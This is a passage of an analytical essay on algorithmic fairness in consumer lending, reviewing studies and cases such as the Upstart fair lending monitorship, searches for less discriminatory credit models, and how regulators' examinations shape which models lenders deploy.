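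Optimization software then searches the possible weights, ruling out regions that cannot contain a better model. It returns the best model found so far and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model that meets the conditions. When the model's disparity equals the bound, no such model can have a lower disparity on that dataset.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of conditions, such as a lender tightening its standards. They found a fairer linear model in every audit, and 14 of the 18 searches reached a provably optimal answer within an hour. When the baseline was a random forest, however, they let each error rate rise by up to half a percentage point. In a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, the baseline's refusal rate among applicants who repaid was 13.9 percentage points higher for those with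 thin credit files than for the rest. The fairer model cut this gap to 3.3 points and had slightly lower error rates.

The comparison in which the fairness constraint appeared to improve accuracy favored the alternative model, because the software had fitted that model to the same applicants on whom the researchers compared the two. The baseline had been fitted to a separate training sample. Gillis and colleagues then tested both models on a third sample. The gap between groups still narrowed in 15 of the 18 audits, and in the home-equity data it fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points. But in 16 of the 18 audits, at least one of the alternative's two error rates was higher than the baseline's, sometimes by only a fraction of a percentage point. In the home-equity data, both were about one point higher.

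The worst results came from a German dataset of 1,000 people, where the software had only 200 to work with. In one audit the baseline approved 34.4% of defaulters in the final test, and the alternative 62.3%. The audits are good evidence that fairer models are common, but much weaker evidence that they are as accurate as the baselines. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders not to adopt the model the search finds, but to treat it as a reason to improve their own.

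### Who should have to search

Under the traditional legal steps, the person who challenges a lending model also has to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes little sense for algorithms, because the developer has the model and the data and a rejected applicant doesn't. The developer already trains many versions to find the most accurate one, and could compare them on disparity with little extra work. If a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate model that discriminates less, the developer can hardly call the chosen model necessary. They conclude that lenders, employers and housing providers should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model with disparate effects.

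This has some precedent. In the early 1970s several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, but the Supreme Court moved the burden to the challenger in 1975.

The argument is convincing about who can search most cheaply, but less helpful about what the lender must do with a fairer model that is slightly less accurate, because it leaves open how close in accuracy the models must be. In consumer credit, the duty to search would now need a new legal basis, since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026. Lenders could still search voluntarily to satisfy a loan buyer or their own risk committee.

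### Separate cut-offs for lower-income neighborhoods

A lender can also keep the same model and change the cut-off. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested this with credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021. The records don't include race, so the study compared lower-income neighborhoods, where the median income was below 80% of the surrounding area's, with other neighborhoods. The models predicted whether someone not currently in default would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

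With a single cut-off for all neighborhoods, chosen to maximize simulated profit, the better of two models approved 85% of the people in lower-income neighborhoods who would repay, compared with 91% of those in other neighborhoods. The researchers then lowered the cut-off for lower-income neighborhoods until the two rates matched.

This raised the share of people in lower-income neighborhoods who were approved and would repay from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and would default from 2.3% to 4.1%. Out of every 100 people in these neighborhoods, about ten more got a loan they would repay and about two more got one they wouldn't. The defaults also hurt the borrowers, because they damage their credit records.

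Meursault and colleagues assumed that one default wipes out the profit on four good loans, and estimated that closing the gap costs about 0.6% of profit. This doesn't fit well with the shares above, because by the same formula, 9.6 more repayers and 1.8 more defaulters per 100 people would add the profit on 2.4 good loans (9.6 − 4 × 1.8). If one default wiped out the profit on six good loans, which the study gives as a possible figure for prime credit cards, the result would be a loss equal to the profit on 1.2 good loans. The 0.6% is best taken as a sign that the cost is small under these assumptions. The measure isn't in dollars, and it uses people's record on existing debts to estimate how they would handle a new loan.

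The more interesting result comes from changing the model and the cut-off together. The study compared logistic regression, a traditional linear method, with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. It set XGBoost's profit with a single cut-off at 1,000:

| | Gap in approval of repayers | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single cut-off | 7 points | just under 990 |
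| XGBoost, separate cut-offs | 0 | just under 995 |
| XGBoost, single cut-off | still open | 1,000 |

A lender that moved from the first row to the second would become fairer and more profitable. The extra profit comes entirely from XGBoost, and the constraint reduces XGBoost's gain by about half. If the lender could have used XGBoost without the constraint, the constraint costs it about 5. But if a regulator distrusted the newer model and would accept it only with separate cut-offs, the constraint would gain the lender about 5.

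The study provides no evidence that any regulator would make this exchange. In 2022 it was also unclear whether the cut-offs were lawful, because neighborhood is correlated with race. Meursault and colleagues suggested that lenders might use special purpose credit programs, an exception in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending to disadvantaged groups. The 2024 audits by Gillis and colleagues partly avoid this legal problem because they reduced disparities by changing the model and still applied one rule to everyone.

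### When one fairness rule conflicts with another

Lenders routinely follow one fairness constraint by using models that ignore race and sex. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences at a large US online lending platform, using 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and every variable in the platform's risk model.

They compared the groups by profit, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return on loans to each group. If loans to one group earn more than loans to others, that group has paid too much for its level of risk.

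| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men paid too little for their risk, and women paid too much. Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations, and neither fully accounted for these gaps. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men defaulted more often, and the platform was aiming for higher returns from them. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so they weren't due only to some borrowers being better at shopping around.

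The most likely cause is miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates differ from actual ones. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or sex. This model predicted too few defaults among Black borrowers and too many among women. Both errors disappeared when they added estimates of race and sex.

Ignoring sex can make a lender's default estimates less accurate. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have identical credit files, and 8 of the women and 12 of the men will default. A model that ignores sex has to give all 200 the same estimate, and the most accurate one is 10%. If the lender loses 60% of a loan on each default, it charges everyone for an expected loss of 6%, though the true figure is 4.8% for the women and 7.2% for the men. More records of the same kind won't help. The lender would have to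 use sex or find a new variable that explains the difference.

The lender can't both treat identical files identically and charge each group for its own risk. Equal approval rates are a third standard, which can conflict with either. In a simulation by Coots and colleagues, adding race and sex to the model lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate rose by 1.5 points. Correcting prices this way would therefore have worsened the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants and improved it for women. It would also have been illegal disparate treatment.

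The rule against using race and sex changed what whole groups of people paid, but measures of overall accuracy would hardly have revealed this. The AUC was 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

The audit's findings are compatible with those of the Philadelphia study, where the model too often turned down people in poorer neighborhoods who would have repaid. The two studies look at different groups and measure different things. A model can underestimate a group's average risk and still refuse more of its members who would have repaid, if more of them have records that look like a defaulter's. The audit covers only one platform and infers race and sex from names and addresses. Because it looks at the prices of loans that the platform made, it can't show whether the platform refused the right people.

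### The Upstart monitorship

Few lenders have let outsiders search their models for fairer alternatives and publish the results. One that did is Upstart, a company whose models approve and price personal loans for banks and investors, partly on the basis of borrowers' education. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report on the project, recounts how it began. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. In December the two of them and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy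 vs. fairness tradeoff?*

Before testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, ranked equally with other colleges.

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was acting as a stand-in for race. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, which was the monitor's trigger for seeking an alternative. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes a search through many combinations of variables and settings. Most candidates were too inaccurate or no fairer. The report concentrates on two, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4:

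| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The points are units of a confidential error measure that covers both default and early repayment. Either model would have raised approvals of Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's adverse impact ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more with either model because it collects a fee on each loan, but the banks and investors that fund the loans would have earned less.

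Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to its future models. That left the parties arguing over how close an alternative's accuracy has to be to the original model's.

### Equal, or within the margin of error?

Upstart measures accuracy by cross-validation. It divides past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The error varies from part to part, so the average is uncertain. Relman Colfax estimated the standard error of the average at 10 points. It proposed that Upstart adopt a fairer model if that model's average error was within 10 points of the baseline's. Model 2 met this standard. Upstart wanted to compare the two models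 part by part and reject the alternative if it was measurably worse.

The two methods can give opposite answers. Here are some invented results:

| Part | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 113 | 3 |
| 3 | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| 4 | 105 | 108 | 3 |
| 5 | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| Average | 100 | 103 | 3 |

The standard error of the baseline's average is about 3.5, so the alternative's 103 is within one standard error of it. But the alternative is worse in every part of the data, and the standard error of the average difference is only 0.3. Both calculations are correct, because the baseline could easily score 103 on a new set of loans, but the alternative would then probably score about 106.

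The monitor's best argument is that a difference can be certain and still not matter. Upstart already deploys models knowing that their error may turn out 10 points higher than expected, and it evidently accepts that risk. In one experiment, Relman Colfax trained an ordinary model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of that later data. The monitor was cautious about the result because it had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove. Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's work, told American Banker that lenders are probably fooling themselves if they think a difference of half a percentage point during development separates profit from loss.

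The final report adds that a lender will rarely adopt a fairer model if it insists that the model perform as well as its baseline. The lender builds the baseline to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, so fairer alternatives often score a little worse. Relman Colfax warns that, under such a requirement, even an elaborate testing program could become "window-dressing". The firm says that, in its experience, some financial institutions accept larger losses in performance than it was asking of Upstart.

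Upstart's best argument is that it depends on capital from the banks and investors that buy its predictions, and they can take their money elsewhere if the loans perform poorly. A recession would make both models' predictions less accurate, so uncertainty about the economy is no reason to choose the one that predicts less accurately under the same conditions. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker that the regulators responsible for banks' safety had not indicated that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Upstart said that its own method could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

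Another weakness of the monitor's margin is that it depends on how much testing the lender does. Relman Colfax calculated that with 15 parts instead of five, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would have barely passed. A lender could make its fairness standard stricter or looser by changing its test procedure, even if the lost accuracy cost the same.

Upstart seems to have been right that comparing the models directly is the better way to estimate the difference between them. But the monitor was right that a detectable difference isn't necessarily important, and its importance has to be measured in money. The estimated 3.6% fall in profit probably overstates the cost of Model 2, because the calculation treats the baseline's predictions as correct and counts every disagreement against Model 2. All three models predicted too many defaults, so some of the people the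 baseline refused would have repaid. Model 2 was also as good as the baseline at predicting default alone, which suggests that its extra errors were mostly about early repayment.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart had not adopted the margin, though it had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger for a search. It had also proposed a special purpose credit program with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the program. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that reasonable people could disagree about the question.

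Whether a lender can accept a 3.6% loss depends on what it gets in return. The bank in the earlier example could accept a 14% loss per application because its committee let the constrained model handle 70,000 applications instead of 40,000. If the committee had allowed only 44,000, the tolerable loss would have been 1/3 × 1/11, or about 3%, and a model that lost as much as Model 2 would not have been worth adopting. Upstart also had more than one gatekeeper to satisfy. A fairer model might have reassured regulators and civil rights groups, but it would have given banks and investors a reason to fund fewer loans.

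## Whether new data or the fairness constraint expands lending

Upstart tests its model for fairness and has reported approving many more applicants than a traditional model would. The tests may not be the reason for the extra lending, because Upstart also uses information that most lenders ignore and analyzes it with a newer kind of algorithm. Premise three is true only if the fairness constraint itself supplies the evidence that persuades a gatekeeper.

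Suppose a lender adopts new data, a new algorithm and a fairness constraint in the same year, and its approval rate rises from 50% to 60%. The new data might account for all ten percentage points. The fairness constraint might even have lowered the rate by two points while the data and algorithm raised it by twelve. Researchers can't tell from the approval rate alone, so they have to study the three changes separately.

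### Why thin credit files make scores noisy

A credit score mostly summarizes how someone has handled past debts. A borrower who has missed one of ten payments (10%) may turn out to be just as reliable over the next 190 as one who has missed two of 200 (1%). Because a shorter record is a noisier guide to the future, people with few past loans (a "thin file") get less accurate scores.

Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) measured the problem by linking the anonymized credit records of 50 million Americans to property and mortgage records. A mortgage lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The AUC of a widely used credit score was 7 to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. If the AUC were 0.80 for other applicants,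 it would be about 0.73 to 0.74 for these groups.

The scoring formula or the credit records could be making scores less precise for disadvantaged groups. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, and also tried giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap in precision much, even with machine learning and hundreds of variables. Differences in the records, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparities in approval rates by about half.

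If missing information is the main problem, the lender needs better records, because a fairness constraint that only changes how a model treats existing records can't do much to fix that problem.

### How better information raises approvals by itself

Suppose 100 applicants have identical thin credit files, and 12 of them will default. The most accurate estimate of each applicant's default risk is 12%, so a lender with a 10% cut-off refuses all 100, including the 88 who would have repaid.

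Now suppose the lender can also see their bank accounts. Sixty applicants keep a steady balance, and three of them (5%) will default. Nine of the other 40 (22.5%) will default. The lender approves the 60 and refuses the 40. It now makes the right decision about 66 applicants instead of 12, and lends to 57 people who repay. The new data has improved both accuracy and access without a fairness constraint.

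The same information can also reduce lending. A lender with a 15% cut-off would approve all 100 applicants before seeing their accounts, but only 60 afterward. More accurate predictions tend to increase approvals at cautious lenders and have a smaller or even negative effect at lenders that accept more risk.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, come closest to separating the causes. They work at the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab, and JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the study. They built a logistic regression and a machine learning model on each of two datasets, credit bureau data alone and credit bureau data plus bank account records. They built all the models to predict default as well as possible and did not search for fairer versions.

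The table shows approval rates for a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 3%.

| Model | All | Black and Hispanic | White | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit data | 65.2% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, credit and bank data | 65.7% | 56.7% | 69.6% | 0.81 |
| Machine learning, credit data | 67.7% | 60.2% | 71.5% | 0.84 |
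| Machine learning, credit and bank data | 68.2% | 60.7% | 71.9% | 0.84 |

A lender that moved from the first row to the last would approve 3 percentage points more applicants and have a slightly better adverse impact ratio. If it also started testing for fairness that year, it could easily credit the tests with both improvements.

Most of the gain came from the algorithm. Machine learning also narrowed the gap in AUC between white borrowers and Black and Hispanic borrowers, from 0.025 to 0.014, while bank data alone left it about the same. This seems to conflict with Blattner and Nelson, who found that better algorithms did little to narrow the gap. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a machine learning model predicted default among young, low-income and minority borrowers more accurately than a standard score, because it handled poor data better.

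The sample may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and Cochran's sample included few people with thin files, who probably have the most to gain from bank data. Everyone in it had recently obtained credit, so the approval rates come from a simulation on people whom some lender had already accepted. For low- and moderate-income borrowers, adding bank data to the logistic regression lowered approvals from 40.3% to 38.5%, though it also reduced approvals of people who went on to default.

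Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank data would allow lenders to score another 18 to 40 million American adults. They assume, based on 2010 figures, that about 50 million adults have no score. They also report the CFPB's revised estimate for 2020, which is about 32 million, so the top of their range is too high.

Bank data also seem to help lenders assess small businesses. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell and Matsumoto, 2025) studied more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders. FinRegLab (2025), which published the study, says the data improved predictions particularly for young companies and for entrepreneurs short of money. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a similar use of bank statements for Malaysian businesses with too little credit history. But a business can also have too little bank history. *CADENCE* (2026), a system for forecasting a business's payments, was developed on about 47 million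 transactions from the lender Slope and covers only customers with at least 180 days of history.

### When more approvals come with less equal prices

A better algorithm can widen access and still favor some groups on price. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), the economist Andreas Fuster and colleagues applied several algorithms to the same traditional information about mortgage borrowers, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, machine learning modestly raised acceptance rates for every group, most of all for Black borrowers. But it also spread the predicted risks over a wider range, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to end up at the low-risk end, and differences in interest rates between the groups grew.

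Suppose an old model gives two borrowers the same 8% risk, and a new one gives them 4% and 9%. If the cut-off is 10%, both still get a loan, but the second now pays more than the first. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) describes Fuster's result as a disproportionate benefit to white and Asian borrowers.

A fairness constraint on prices might therefore remove some of the algorithm's gains, even while a lender's approvals were rising. The lender's overall figures would show only the net result.

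### The figures Upstart gave the regulator

In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to act against the product Upstart had described. In return, Upstart agreed to report how its model compared with a traditional one. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* gave the main results in 2019:

| | Change from the traditional model |
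|---|---|
| Applicants approved | +27% |
| Average APR on approved loans | −16% |
| Approvals in each race, ethnicity and sex group tested | +23% to +29% |
| Average APR in each of those groups | −15% to −17% |
| Approvals, FICO scores of 620 to 660 | about double |
| Approvals, applicants under 25 | +32% |
| Approvals, incomes under $50,000 | +13% |

The APR, or annual percentage rate, is the yearly cost of a loan including certain fees, and FICO is a widely used credit score. All the changes are relative, so an approval rate of 40%, for example, would rise to about 51%, and an APR of 25% would fall to 21%.

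Upstart produced these figures by simulation, comparing its model's decisions on its own applicants with those of a hypothetical model that used only traditional application and credit file variables, without machine learning. The CFPB did not replicate the analysis, and it explained that the results combine the effects of machine learning with those of alternative data, meaning information outside the standard credit file.

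The simulation can't measure the effect of the fairness constraint, because Upstart had checked that the traditional model complied with discrimination law and was also testing its own model for fairness under the plan it had agreed with the CFPB. The 27% difference probably came from the models' different data and algorithms.

The comparison also can't measure the effect of permission, because it used the same applicants for both models and so gave them the same scope. The no-action letter may have affected whether Upstart could use its model at all, or how many banks would adopt it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what Upstart and its partners would have done without the letter.

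The figures aren't very informative about equality either. If one group's approvals rose by 23% and another's by 29%, an adverse impact ratio of 0.84 could have fallen to 0.80 or risen to 0.88, depending on which group gained more. The CFPB said the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the plan. But testing one characteristic at a time can miss problems. Kim and colleagues found in data on more than 100,000 Spanish microloans that lending could look fair for broad groups but less fair for combinations of characteristics such as sex, age and single parenthood.

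Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, studied Upstart's records in more detail and found that the traditional model Upstart used for its regulatory reports would have been 70% more likely to reject applicants. The people who gained most were "invisible primes", who have low scores and short credit histories but seldom default. Many lenders would never consider some of these applicants. Di Maggio and colleagues note that Marcus and SunTrust required a score of at least 660 for a personal loan, and SoFi 680. These minimums may help explain why approvals rose so sharply between 620 and 660.

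The published version of *Invisible Primes* also separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. The gains for invisible primes came mainly from the alternative data, and the more sophisticated model added further gains where credit reports contained more information. This fits Zhao and Cochran's results, since most people in their sample had fuller files and the algorithm mattered more. But the paper isn't fully independent confirmation of Upstart's figures, because Carmichael worked at Upstart and the study's original benchmark was again Upstart's traditional model.

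### What supermarket purchases reveal

Alternative data do not always help the group with thinner credit files. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, obtained the records of 30,005 people who had a credit card and a supermarket loyalty card from the same conglomerate, which operates in Asia and Africa. Their model had an AUC of 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women, about 2.3% lower, when it used only financial and personal information.

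They then added purchases from 410 product categories, one category at a time, to the model's data, which never included anyone's gender. About half of the categories narrowed the gap in accuracy, a quarter widened it, and a quarter made no significant difference. Purchases of bar soap shifted accuracy furthest in women's favor, and purchases of frozen nuggets and breaded meat shifted it furthest against them.

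Two properties of the data explain much of this variation. One is whether purchases in a category predict default better for women or for men. The other is how well those purchases reveal a shopper's gender, because a model that can indirectly tell men from women can learn a different pattern for each. Data on feminine hygiene products and canned meat were about equally good at revealing gender, but the hygiene data widened the gap and the canned meat data narrowed it. A rule against any data that reveal gender would therefore exclude some data that narrow the gap.

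A fairness constraint could therefore help a lender choose its data. A lender that had to check how each new source affects women might keep the data on canned meat and drop the data on frozen nuggets. This would improve the model, but it would not widen what the model is allowed to do. It might also reduce overall accuracy, because only 56% of the categories improved it, and some narrowed the gap while adding noise.

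Lee and Yang measured accuracy among existing cardholders, so their study doesn't show how many more women would get cards. Women in the sample defaulted more often than men (9.7% versus 8.0%), so a more accurate model would not necessarily approve more of them.

### Making risky data safe to use

Some alternative data, such as zip codes and education, could predict default well but might also serve as an illegal stand-in for race. If a lender could remove the part of the prediction that depends on race, a regulator might let it use data that would otherwise be too risky. That would be about the clearest permission effect one could expect in lending.

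Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, proposes a way to do this. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each of two neighborhoods:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White residents | 90 | 10 |
| Black residents | 10 | 90 |
| Default rate, white residents | 4% | 6% |
| Default rate, Black residents | 8% | 10% |
| Estimate without race | 4.4% | 9.6% |
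| Debiased estimate | 4% | 6% |

Living in South is associated with 2 points more risk for residents of either race. But a model given only the neighborhood estimates a difference of 5.2 points, because it partly uses neighborhood as a proxy for race. Lam's method includes race during training so that the model can learn separately how risk varies with race and with neighborhood. When the model scores real applicants, it treats all of them as white, which reduces the estimated difference between the neighborhoods to 2 points.

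The debiased model predicts ten defaults among the 200 residents, but 14 will occur. To cover its losses, the lender would have to raise its default estimates for everyone.

Lam tested the method on a public survey of mortgage borrowers, using three models. The first used all 1,012 variables, including race. The second imitated lenders' usual practice by leaving out 89 of them: race and the variables most correlated with being Black. The third, the debiased model, used all the variables but treated every applicant as white. Across 30 runs, leaving out the variables reduced the AUC significantly, and the debiased model recovered most of the loss. The first model was still slightly more accurate.

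So debiasing may constrain lenders less than discarding data does. But Lam doesn't report that any regulator has allowed a lender to use it, and warns that Regulation B may forbid it. The regulation bars lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring. Lam asks policymakers to reconsider this rule. Removing disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026 didn't solve the problem, because using race in training raises a question of disparate treatment.

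The method also fails when a variable has almost no overlap between groups. Very few white students attend historically Black colleges, so a model can't learn how attending one would affect a white borrower's risk. Lam would remove or replace such values. But the complaint against Upstart centered on colleges that mainly serve minority students, so the method would have been least useful for the colleges most in dispute.

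Upstart adjusted its own data on these colleges and kept using education data afterward, which is closer to a real example. Calling this a permission effect would require showing that a regulator or funder would otherwise have made Upstart stop, and its continued use of the data is only weak evidence of that.

### The case that fairness rules kept useful data out

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that the traditional fairness constraint has often led lenders to avoid data and models that would have helped them recognize creditworthy minority applicants. They attribute this to regulators and courts, which have focused on whether groups get equal approval rates and prices and neglected whether lenders' predictions are equally accurate for each group.

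They imagine a lender that uses an accurate score for one group and flips a coin for the other. If it approves half of each group, the approval rates are equal, but the second group gets worse treatment. Suppose that group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. By flipping a coin, the lender approves 50 applicants, including about 30 of the repayers. With a better model, it might approve only 45 applicants, but include 40 of the repayers. If the lender approves 60% of some other group, switching to the better model lowers the adverse impact ratio from 0.83 to 0.75. A lender that follows the 80% rule would see that as a warning sign, although about ten more creditworthy people now get loans.

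Caro and colleagues then simulated 81 new variables that a lender might add to its model. Many widened the gap in approval rates between groups but narrowed the gap in accuracy, measured as the share of repayers approved in each group. They propose that regulators set an explicit exchange rate between the two gaps. For instance, a variable might widen the approval gap by 0.5 points and narrow the accuracy gap by 1.2. If the regulator weighted the accuracy gap half as much as the approval gap, the improvement in accuracy would count as 0.6 points, and the variable would pass. A regulator that gave accuracy no weight would object to the variable.

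The coin-flip argument shows convincingly that equal approval rates are not enough. The evidence that the legal doctrine held back useful data is much weaker. A simulation can show that such data could exist, but not how much real data lenders gave up. Most of the enforcement cases that Caro and colleagues describe concern loan officers and car dealers who had discretion to raise interest rates, rather than lenders that wanted to use new data. They also say payday loan records could improve accuracy while widening racial gaps, but report that at least two of the three big credit bureaus were already starting to include these records.

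Their more persuasive point is that regulators never said how much accuracy would justify how much disparity, so a cautious lender might avoid a useful variable even if no regulator would have objected. A clearer constraint could therefore lead to wider use of such variables, even if it was no more lenient. This supports a version of the permission argument, but it depends on regulators explaining what they will accept.

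Removing disparate impact from Regulation B provides a rough test. If the doctrine was keeping lenders from using helpful data, they should now begin to use more of it. They may still hesitate, because a later administration could restore the doctrine and the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages.

### A comparison that would isolate the constraint

Upstart's simulation, Zhao and Cochran's models, and Lam's test all leave out the gatekeeper's decision. A better study would keep the data and algorithm fixed, vary only the fairness constraint and the evidence about it, and record what gatekeepers allow.

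Suppose a company sells an underwriting model to 90 similar banks, each of which receives 100,000 applications a year. The company divides the banks into three groups at random. One group gets the unconstrained model without any fairness results. Another gets the same model with its fairness results. The third gets a constrained model, built with the same data and algorithm, along with its results. Each bank's risk committee decides how many applications the new model may handle, and the bank's older model, which approves 50% of applicants, handles the rest. The average bank in each group might look like this:

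| | Applications allowed | Approved by new model | Approved by older model | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, no results | 40,000 | 24,000 (60%) | 30,000 | 54,000 |
| Unconstrained, with results | 50,000 | 30,000 (60%) | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| Constrained, with results | 70,000 | 40,600 (58%) | 15,000 | 55,600 |

Here the constrained model handles 30,000 more applications than the model without results, but the bank approves only 1,600 more people. Showing the committee the results accounts for 1,000 of them, and the constraint for 600. The middle group is essential because the committee may only want to know how a model performs, and then testing the model would be enough to get permission without changing it. The study would also have to follow the loans, since approving 600 more people is no benefit if most of them default.

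Few companies would agree to this experiment, because it requires them to sell some banks a model without any fairness results. A more practical version would use gatekeepers, such as loan buyers, that start requiring a fairness test in different years. A researcher could then check whether each buyer, after adding the requirement, bought more loans from lenders whose data and algorithms had stayed the same.

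## How evidence of fairness becomes permission to lend

Without an experiment like that, a good way to learn how gatekeepers decide is to ask the people who have to get models past them, as Black and colleagues did in their 35 interviews. The interviews ended before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so they describe a time when lenders expected federal examiners to ask about disparities. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part, and some interviewees may have made their employers sound more careful than they were.

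### From risk rating to examination

Practices varied a lot between lenders, but the interviewees' accounts fit together into roughly seven steps:

1. Compliance staff rate the model's fair lending risk, which is high for models that approve or price loans.
2. They review the model's variables. They ask whether each one has an intuitive connection with repayment, and then check whether it correlates closely with race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists, and modelers can't use anything on the red list.
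3. They test the model's results for disparities, often with the adverse impact ratio. Another common measure is the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5.
4. If the disparity exceeds the lender's own threshold, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.
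5. They write a memo for the regulator that covers the model, its variables, its performance and the test results. The memo also says whether they found any viable alternatives and why the lender did or didn't adopt them.
6. A business executive decides whether to use the model.
7. Examiners from the regulator later inspect the lender's work. They can direct the lender to fix a problem and can start enforcement proceedings if it doesn't.

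The bank in the earlier examples had a risk committee that could refuse to let a model handle more applications. The fair lending staff in these interviews only advise the executive, and the examiners have plenty of power but don't approve models in advance. So before launch, the executive needs confidence that the bank could defend the model later. Regulatory defensibility means having the records to show a regulator or court why the bank used a model and what alternatives it tried.

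This weakens premise one, that permission limits how much people use a system. An executive who expects a large profit from a model can accept the legal risk and launch it anyway. But the review still takes time, and the prospect of an examination gives the fair lending staff influence they wouldn't otherwise have.

### Why examiners mattered more than lawsuits

Financial regulators routinely examine lenders, whether or not anyone has complained, while the federal agency that enforces the ban on employment discrimination almost always waits for a complaint. Black and colleagues found that this difference had a large effect. Their interviewees said that examinations drove most of their fairness work and that private lawsuits mattered much less. One lawyer's institution searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam".

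Several people doubted the work would happen without this pressure. An outside vendor said companies test their models "because they're afraid of regulation", not out of kindness. Fair lending staff at one company used other lenders' legal settlements to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. Another vendor, who hadn't seen regular bias testing in insurance, expected companies there to start only if someone required it.

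A lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate can increase a company's legal risk, presumably because a bank that finds a disparity and keeps the model has created evidence against itself. A bank may want the permission that good test results would bring, but it has to run the test before it knows the results. This is another reason why a constraint might need to be required by law even if it benefits the company.

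Examiners' expectations also affected which tests lenders ran. The CFPB published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, and the method became an industry standard despite its known errors. One vendor said the paper gave lenders something to "coalesce around". But when regulators seemed satisfied with tests for race and sex, some lenders lost interest in testing for other legally protected characteristics.

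### Records that win permission without reducing disparities

The law required lenders only to justify disparities, not to eliminate them, so a good record could help a bank use a model that was no fairer than before. One engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search for alternatives, and that this is very different from wanting to find one.

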